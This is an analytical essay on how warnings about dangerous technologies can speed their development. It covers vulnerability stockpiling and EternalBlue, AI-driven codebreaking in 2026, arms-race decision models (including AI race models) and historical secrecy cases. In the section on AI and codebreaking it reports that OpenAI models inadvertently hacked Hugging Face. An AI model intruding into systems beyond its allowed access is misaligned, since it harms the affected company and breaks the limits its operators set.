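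Which of the two rates an agency uses can determine whether it should keep a flaw secret or report it. Suppose an agency values a year's use of a flaw at $10 million and expects $100 million of damage if a hostile group finds it during that year. Keeping the flaw secret makes sense only if the chance of such a discovery is below 10 percent. At RAND's 5.7 percent, the expected damage is $5.7 million, so the agency should keep it secret. At Harvard's 12.7 percent, the expected damage is $12.7 million, so the agency should tell the software's maker.

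The difference grows if the agency holds its flaws for several years. The table shows how many of 100 flaws others would find if the yearly risk stayed the same.

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Found after one year | Found after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6 | 25 |
| 12.7% (Harvard, all software) | 13 | 49 |
| 21.9% (Harvard, Android) | 22 | 71 |

The five-year figures based on Harvard's rates are probably too high, because more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in both Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and the rate then levelled off. Herr and colleagues use Android, which had 287 serious flaws on record in 2016, to show how much the rate matters. A second party would find 17 of those flaws at a rediscovery rate of 6 percent and 63 at a rate of 21.9 percent.

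RAND's sample is probably closer to a government's stockpile, since RAND chose a group whose exploits resembled what an advanced state might hold. Harvard's sample is larger, and other researchers can check most of it. But both studies count mainly people who published or reported what they found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry more about a foreign agency finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret, which neither study could observe. Many of the finders they did count, however, were honest, and their reports led to repairs instead of attacks.

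Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be so plentiful that repairing one leaves attackers with many others, or so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to come across the same one. Either explanation would support keeping a stockpile, but Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that any chance of a rival finding the same flaw may be too much if the consequences are severe enough.

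### EternalBlue

Neither rate includes theft, which can expose a whole collection of flaws at once. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of valuable intelligence, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

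Four weeks later, on 12 May, WannaCry began to spread. It was ransomware, a program that locks files so that attackers can demand payment, and it used EternalBlue to move between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals and clinics cancelled some 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models cyber risks, estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

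On 27 June 2017, an attack called NotPetya started in Ukraine and spread to companies elsewhere. Sebenius (2017) reported that it appeared to be the second global ransomware attack in two months to use stolen NSA tools. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no reliable way to recover their files. Western governments blamed the Russian military. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, later confirmed to Wired an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The figure is rough because it depends on how one values lost business, and many victims never published their losses.

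There is a strong case that the NSA's EternalBlue tool hastened WannaCry, because the attackers used the stolen exploit within weeks of its publication. They might eventually have found the flaw on their own, but in five years no one is known to have done so. The case is weaker for NotPetya, which could also spread using stolen passwords and so would have done some damage without EternalBlue.

WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw, so its victims were mostly people who had not installed it. Reporting the flaw earlier would have given owners five years instead of two months to update or replace their machines, and far more of them would have done so. Attackers would also have had to write their own exploit, without a finished one to copy. An earlier patch would still have shown them where to look, and some owners would have ignored it for years.

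It is less clear that fear led to the stockpiling. The former officials described EternalBlue mainly as a source of intelligence, and an agency with no worries about foreign hackers would still have wanted it. EternalBlue is therefore good evidence that secret stockpiles can arm an enemy, but only weak evidence that fear of hackers creates them.

The public knows about EternalBlue because someone stole it. If the NSA used another flaw for ten years to stop attacks on American hospitals, and Microsoft then happened to remove it in a routine rewrite, outsiders would probably never hear of it, even if a Russian agency had been using the same flaw all along. Known incidents therefore cannot show whether keeping flaws does more good than harm. The leak provided one small sample of what the NSA held. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws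 in it, but they advise scepticism about this 20 percent rate because nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the agency's stock.

### AI and codebreaking in 2026

AI systems can now search for software flaws. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit them on its own across a very wide range of software. Companies can use such models to repair their products, and attackers can use them to break in. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The following month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking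 abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

AI probably makes stockpiling riskier than it was in 2017. The Harvard team observed that when a search tool is widely available, hostile groups are more likely to be using it too. If thousands of people run a few similar models over the same code, they should find the same flaws more often than experts working by hand. An agency that relied on RAND's rediscovery rate today could badly overestimate how long its stockpiled flaws will stay secret.

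Weaknesses in encryption are harder to deal with than most software flaws. The maker of a faulty program can issue a repair, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses it has to move to another, which takes years. Much of the internet was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, when researchers at Anthropic used Claude in July 2026 to weaken HAWK, one of the candidates for the new standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because people were still choosing the replacements, provided that AI did not turn out to solve every hard problem on which encryption could be based.

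AI companies were also finding weaknesses in encryption methods already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

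On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum methods. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly, and said that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they will not publish their methods.

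So far the clearest effect of these discoveries has been faster defence. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. But the announcements also signalled to every capable laboratory that AI can find weaknesses in current encryption. Staying silent would have carried some risk too. Rumours of a broken cipher were already circulating online, and silence can itself be a clue, as when Georgy Flerov inferred an American bomb project from what was missing in physics journals.

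Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasons that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Officials who want a pause can answer that nobody can steal a result that nobody has produced, and that even the NSA could not keep its own tools, such as EternalBlue, safe. Their argument is strongest if rivals would take years to find the weaknesses themselves, but if rivals would need only months, a pause would mostly delay defenders.

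The joint statement is slight evidence that a third laboratory could find such weaknesses, since two companies found them separately within a few months. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and both have unusually strong unreleased models. Chinese laboratories might be close behind or far behind, and any that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

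On 7 December, Abdullahi (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on AI cryptography research. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has two possible reasons to want the details kept secret. Until the internet has moved to the new encryption methods, the agency will be one of the few organisations that know where the old ones are weak, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether it is using that knowledge.

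## Models of how a warning becomes a programme

In the precedents so far, warnings led to more of a technology by at least six routes. Several usually operated at once, so it is hard to tell from the record which one mattered. Simple models can separate the routes and show what each one assumes.

### Six routes from fear to building

A warning can lead to a programme by persuading officials that a weapon may be feasible, even if no rival is pursuing it. To make an official take a weapon seriously, a scientist has to explain why it might work. An official who had dismissed the idea as too remote learns that competent people disagree, and the project starts to look like a better use of money than competing projects. James Conant changed his mind about uranium in this way.

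A warning can lead a country to build a weapon first, to deter a rival. Someone warns that an enemy may get a weapon against which there is no defence. The only protection anyone can suggest is the ability to retaliate in kind, so the threatened country starts its own programme. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued for a British bomb on these grounds.

People who want to study a threat may end up making it, because they need a specimen to test their defences against and cannot get the enemy's. The American plan to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax followed this reasoning.

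Alarm also attracts talent and money. Ambitious people learn from a warning that a subject matters, and investors learn that it may soon be profitable. Some of the newcomers work on safety, but others build the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's early history is an example.

Once a programme has a staff, contracts and half-finished factories, it becomes hard to stop. Stopping would waste what the government has already spent and end careers, and the people who know most about the programme would lose by ending it. New purposes replace the original fear, as they did at Los Alamos.

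Finally, people who gain from a fear can promote it. They often have the best access to information about the threat, so outsiders struggle to contradict them. Their budgets grow, which gives them more influence over the next estimate. The US Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles fit this pattern.

### When building looks worthwhile

The simplest decision rule for a government that fears a rival is to build the weapon if

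p × L > C + D

Here p is the chance that the rival will succeed if the government does nothing, and L is the loss if the rival succeeds. C is the cost of the government's own programme, and D is the danger that the programme adds, for instance through accidents or theft.

Suppose the loss would be 100, the programme costs 6, and it adds no danger. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of success, the government builds because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the cost. At 2 percent, the expected loss is only 2, so it does not build. The decision changes at 6 percent. Probably no intelligence agency can reliably tell a 10 percent chance from a 2 percent chance of something that has never happened.

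Counting the added danger makes restraint more likely. If the programme carries a 5 percent chance of an accident as bad as the rival's success, D is 5 and the decision changes at 11 percent, so a 10 percent chance no longer justifies building.

Warnings about a rival raise p, while warnings about the technology itself raise D, which favours restraint. Warnings about the technology can also raise L, because a more destructive weapon is worse for an enemy to have. Suppose a physicist persuades the government that the weapon is four times as destructive as it thought. If p is 2 percent, the expected loss rises from 2 to 8, and a government that ignores the danger of its own programme builds, although it has learned nothing new about the rival. If the government had instead put that danger at 1 and also raises it to 4, the total against building is 10, which exceeds the expected loss of 8, so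 it still holds back. A warning about a weapon's destructiveness is therefore safer when it also makes people think about accidents at home.

The rule can explain some momentum without assuming that anyone is irrational. Suppose a government starts a programme when it puts the chance at 10 percent, then learns that the true figure is 2 percent. It would not start the programme now, but if it has already spent 5 of the 6, finishing costs only 1 more, which is less than the expected loss of 2. This reasoning cannot explain why the Manhattan Project continued to the end, because by late 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero.

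If the loss is large enough, even a very small chance that the rival succeeds justifies a programme. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies a programme that costs 6. *Are you really in a race?* warns that AI researchers may one day back a sprint because they think a rival has more than a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first. Under the rule, a 10 percent chance is enough only if the loss exceeds ten times the cost and added danger combined. Someone who thinks the rival's victory would end everything worth having will believe the loss passes that threshold, unless they believe their own programme could cause a loss on the same scale.

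The rule can also be used to estimate the value of Belfield's advice to make sure that a race exists. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would otherwise succeed, the government builds, at a cost of 6. If it could learn for certain whether the rival would succeed, it would build in only one case out of ten, at an average cost of 0.6. The knowledge is therefore worth 5.4, nearly as much as the programme costs. For AI, Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are in use, and what governments spend.

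The rule tacitly assumes that being first protects a country for good. Bostrom points out that some weapons reach a level beyond which they are hard to improve, and suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to that level. Eventually every serious competitor reaches it and the leader's advantage disappears. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance as slowly as it safely can.

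### How two countries that only want safety start a race

So far the rival's chance has been fixed, but in practice the rival may respond. Suppose the rival has a 10 percent chance if the country does nothing, but building provokes it into a programme with a 5 percent chance of finishing first. Building then prevents an expected loss of only 5, which is less than its cost. If the provoked rival would have a 25 percent chance, building makes the country less safe even if it costs nothing.

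The table extends this to two countries in the same position. It shows the expected loss to one of them, including the cost of 6 if it builds. The numbers are invented.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 2 | 50 |
| This country builds | 6 | 31 |

If neither country has a programme, each faces a 2 percent chance that the other will get the weapon anyway. If only one builds, it pays 6 and is safe, while the other faces a 50 percent chance of losing 100. If both build, each pays 6 and faces a 25 percent chance of losing 100.

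Both countries do best if neither builds, and neither has a reason to start as long as it trusts the other not to. But a country that is sure the other is building should build too, because an expected loss of 31 is better than one of 50. With these numbers, it should build once it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the other has started. Suppose a false warning raises one country's estimate from 5 percent to 20 percent. It builds, the other country sees the programme and responds, and both end up with an expected loss of 31 instead of 2. Because both programmes are now real, the people who gave the false warning appear to have been right.

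This is the security dilemma, which *Are you really in a race?* traces to John Herz in 1950 and Robert Jervis in 1978. The paper treats mistaken races as one form of it. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a rival cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Biodefense and computer intrusions are hard for a rival to recognise as defensive.

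In this example, reliable inspection would solve the problem, because two countries that could prove they were not building the weapon would both hold back. This assumes that they want only safety. If being the only country with the weapon were worth more than 4, each would build it even when certain that the other had not. Reassurance would then fail, and they would need an agreement that punished cheating. Much of the disagreement about a race is therefore about whether the rival is afraid or ambitious, which cannot be determined from its weapons programme alone.

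### Trading safety for speed

Fear can also affect how carefully competitors work once a race is under way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.4, the winner's AI has a 40 percent chance of working as intended and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

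A team with capability of 1.5 and safety of 0.4 scores 1.1, so it beats a team with capability of 1.2 and safety of 0.3, which scores 0.9. The weaker team could have won by taking no precautions, but disaster would then have been certain.

The level of danger depends on the number of teams, their enmity and the range of their capabilities. Enmity is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and the higher the maximum, the less a team can gain by cutting precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

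Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are the chances of disaster. Less enmity and a greater role for capability each make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams, the percentages in the top row become 60, 67 and 67.

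Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the danger. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, cannot tell whether cutting precautions would win them the race or only make a win they would have had anyway more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the danger comes from a close runner-up, because the leader has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by taking even fewer. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3.

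The bottom row is an exception. At lower enmity, and when capability matters less, it can be safer for each team to know about all the teams than only about itself. So the usual summary, that information makes races dangerous, is too strong.

In this model, a warning that portrays the rival as monstrous would raise enmity and therefore increase the danger. Teams that neglect safety score higher, which suggests that they finish sooner, but the model does not translate scores into completion dates. It also does not let teams stay out of the race, so it cannot explain how a warning starts one.

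### Should rivals know how they compare?

In that model the highest score always wins, so luck in research has no effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by varying how decisive a small lead is. In its formula, a state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when decisiveness is 10.

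Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. Public knowledge is safer in less decisive races because cutting precautions does little to improve a state's chances when luck matters a lot, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. The researchers expect early research to be less decisive than the final stages, so openness should help most at the start.

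A warning may also do harm by making the race seem more decisive. People who hear that a powerful technology is certain and close may conclude that a small lead will settle the race, and cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against unfounded hype for this reason, but a well-founded warning that the technology was close would have the same effect.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile gap, when Americans thought they were behind and built quickly. The example supports their argument but doesn't quite fit their model, in which states may not know a rival's capability, but their beliefs are true and they know the real range of possibilities. American officials believed an estimate that was many times too high. Neither model includes threat inflation, which matters so much in the historical cases.

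*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a competition in which two states can wait before using a technology. Both gain knowledge of it over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state may use the most powerful version it can make, use a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off until it has learned more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

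Improving safety can then make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is behind. If the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster at each use, both states hold off while the gap lasts. Below about 17 percent, both use it at full power. Reducing the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would raise the total danger because both states would stop waiting. Conversely, a warning that convinces leaders a technology is very dangerous can produce restraint without a treaty. This result depends on states having the option to wait and on leaders believing what they hear about the risk.

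Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the lagging state is. Hatz, reviewing the nuclear literature, draws a lesson from this work about the dangers of closely matched competitors. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the lagging state has little chance of winning. But when enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because the teams in their model cannot wait and learn.

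These results complicate Belfield's advice but don't overturn it. Finding out whether a rival has a programme at all is different from both sides learning exactly how close they are. A rival without a programme is as far behind as it can be, and in all three models a race is comparatively safe when one side is too far behind to have a real chance. But an investigation may instead find that the rival is close. In the top row of the table, if everyone knows everything, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in one race in four. In the other three quarters of races, the average chance of disaster is 56 percent. Belfield's advice is best when the estimate of the rival's strength is probably inflated, as in 1960, and riskier when the rival may be closer than anyone thinks, as in 1949.

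None of these models covers a government that secretly learns the truth about a rival while the rival stays ignorant, either. Spying usually provides this one-sided knowledge, which is mostly what Belfield recommends. On a related point, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supposes that rival AI companies can observe one another's internal capabilities only after a delay, when a company puts them into public use.

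The decision to enter a race has received less attention. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say that public knowledge keeps actors from wrongly believing they are behind and then entering a dangerous race. This is plausible, but their model cannot establish it because both states start out racing. They acknowledge this in the full paper, and note that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does let each of two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and gives the costs at which each choice is in a state's own interest.

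### When the warning itself supplies the information

The race models concern what competitors know about each other. People can also learn about the technology itself from a warning, and Bostrom's account of information hazards is more useful for explaining this. Besides idea hazards and attention hazards, he describes a "data hazard", which comes from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid presentation has effects that a dry account of the same facts would not. A novel about atomic war or a bag of sugar shown on television could have such an effect even on people who already knew the facts.

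An attention hazard works by narrowing a search. Suppose a group can attempt only one of twenty possible weapons, and only one of the twenty is within its abilities. Choosing at random, it has a 5 percent chance of picking that one. If officials publicly worry about five of the weapons and the group chooses among those, its chance rises to 20 percent if the feasible weapon is included and falls to zero if it is not. The warnings that caught Ayman al-Zawahiri's attention seem to have been closer to the second case, since al-Qaeda failed to make a biological weapon. An attention hazard therefore speeds development only when the warning points to something the listener can do.

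Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes the false claim that germ weapons were simple to produce, even though that claim attracted attention in the same way. Bostrom notes that when partial information creates the danger, the best response may be to provide more. In this case, that would have meant explaining how hard the weapons were to make.

Silence is an unreliable alternative to warning, as Georgy Flerov's letter to Stalin showed. Bostrom thinks the right response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the risk.

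### Do people behave like this?

Competitors in the race models choose by calculation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they play such a race for money. They analysed the choices of 338 people, matched in pairs, who each acted as a company developing a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. But unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

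Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict who would play unsafely, but the opponent's previous choice did. For a player who had just chosen safely and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

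If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, telling competitors how dangerous a technology is may change their behaviour less than telling them what a rival is doing. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only in analyses they had not planned, and they caution that these do not establish cause. In the game, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. People might behave differently if their carelessness could ruin everyone, or if they had months to think and colleagues to argue with.

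Even if the models matched the experiment perfectly, they would not show how often warnings speed up a technology, because their results depend on assumed values for enmity, cost and the rival's chance. Finding the frequency would require knowing how often those values occur in the real world, and counting the warnings that led to nothing as well as those that led to a programme. Most of the values are hard to observe even in hindsight. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and suggest inferring it from the certainty that scientists and officials expressed at the time. By that test, uranium research became more decisive between 1940 and 1942. But over the same period the Americans received the British report and entered the war, so several of the quantities in these models were probably changing at once.

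## Comparing warnings that brought speed with warnings that brought restraint

In nearly all the cases so far, people became afraid of a technology and then built more of it. Learning when warnings lead to restraint also requires looking at cases where someone asked for a halt, whether or not anyone listened.

### The physicists' secret

Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals nearly succeeded before it failed in April 1939. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart (1976) reconstructed the campaign from the physicists' letters and telegrams.

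The most important result was the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because that number determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Only two groups were measuring it, one at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. In March the Paris group reported that some neutrons are released but had not established how many. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers so that journals could record who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to help. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along with the attempt.

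The French cabled back that the idea was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had seen an American news report suggesting that the Washington group had already published the key result. It had not, and Szilard explained the mistake the next day, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish anyway. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away because they imagined one made of tons of natural uranium. They wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else published first. They could also hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February, two days after Szilard's first letter, to say that he was working on fission too, but he had not mentioned secrecy.

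On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and Soviet physicists may have written to their Academy of Sciences for the same reason. MIRI's summary of Grace's study says that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That probably overstates the paper's effect, since the Columbia group had similar results and fission was already famous. Still, publishing a measurement led scientists in at least two countries to write to their governments within weeks, which Szilard's warnings had failed to do in five years.

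A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked. By then scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission because of the war, but Americans had not. When Szilard asked the Uranium Committee for help that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted plutonium. George Pegram, who had ruled against secrecy the year before, asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of carbon. On 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

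Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, arranged for editors to send him papers on fission so that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences could decide which to withhold. Within weeks the committee was censoring the whole American field. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence admitted that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

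Several things had changed since Joliot-Curie's refusal. The main competitors were already silent, France was falling, and the request came from a national academy instead of a man without a job. But the physicists only stopped publishing. They continued their experiments, and their silence protected an American bomb project.

It is unclear how much the silence hurt Germany. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war, because the Germans had rejected graphite for their reactors. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the Germans do not appear to have noticed it. Grace concludes that secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", which seems about right, and keeping quiet was a sensible choice even if it turned out to make no difference.

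### What Flerov noticed

Ord writes that the Soviets realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of well-known scientists were vanishing from the journals. That date is almost certainly too early, because American censorship only became effective in the summer of 1940 and a gap in the journals takes time to notice. Georgy Flerov, who noticed the gap, wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. The Linda Hall Library says that he had found no papers on fission from England, the United States or Germany in two years. That is roughly right for the United States, but German physicists went on publishing about nuclear physics throughout the war.

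Flerov had wanted a Soviet programme long before he noticed the missing articles, which gave him a better argument for it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he had joined in proposing research on chain reactions in 1940, and after the German invasion he gave a seminar arguing that the work should resume. Maslov had raised the military use before him. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged a military programme, relying mostly on papers published abroad.

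It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, and spies probably mattered more. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. After more intelligence arrived, some of it about German work, Stalin signed an order on 28 September 1942 to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit secret reports with getting the Kremlin interested.

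Even if the letter was decisive, it hastened only a small laboratory project, which Stalin turned into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Flerov's inference is therefore good evidence that secrecy can reveal a secret, but it does little to show that this secrecy brought the Soviet bomb forward by much. Open publication had also helped the Soviets. In 1941 two of their physicists used a paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of material. Peierls had published the paper openly after wondering whether he should.

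Deleting published information can be worse than leaving it in print. The first edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about "reactor poisoning", a build-up of waste products that can stop a reactor. The Americans cut it from the second edition. Ord reports that the Soviets compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

### The Baruch Plan

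In September 1945 Vannevar Bush warned President Truman that one path led to "a secret arms race on atomic energy". Bush argued, in a passage reproduced in Grace's interview with Wellerstein, that the United States could not keep its science from the Russians without keeping it from most American scientists. He wanted international control. Bohr had made a similar case to Roosevelt and Churchill during the war, but Churchill dismissed it.

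This time the warning became official policy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

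Hatz collects later scholars' explanations. Some blame growing tension between the powers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Others emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. A Soviet official had reason to think so, because under the plan his country would stop its own work and open itself to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would always know how to build more. A few weeks into the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific and invited Soviet observers to watch.

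Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The review of Holloway's book says that Stalin would have refused even if Baruch had left the veto alone. Holloway himself began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him. But he also notes that Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks on the matter between Hiroshima and June 1946. By then the Soviet crash programme was ten months old, so the plan did not cause it.

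International limits came later. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty let them keep their own weapons, which made it much easier for them to accept.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons that the United States already had. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that by the late 1960s the American arsenal held two kinds of lethal agent, three that disabled people and two that destroyed crops. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

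The warning came largely from scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had encouraged more than 5,000 of them to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague of Meselson's, ran into him at an airport while looking into the question. Meselson's case was practical as well as moral. He argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, so it had nothing to gain by showing others how to make a cheap substitute.

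The petition was one influence among several. Congress was pressing for changes after nerve gas from an Army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon complained that nobody had reviewed the policy for more than fifteen years. He also wanted to be seen making peace during the Vietnam War, and he did not think he needed the weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, the country would respond with nuclear weapons.

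On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons. He added toxins, the poisons that living things make, in February 1970, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next three years. He let defensive research continue, so the Nixon Foundation's statement that he stopped "all research" is wrong. He backed a British proposal for a treaty but did not wait for one, and a State Department history calls the decision unilateral.

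The decision restrained only the United States. Two years later, the Soviet Union approved a great expansion of its own programme. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Yeltsin later admitted the programme had continued throughout the Cold War. Restraint by one country does not reliably produce restraint in another. But it is hard to see what the United States lost, since Nixon's reason for not needing germ weapons held whether or not the Soviets had them.

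### Recombinant DNA

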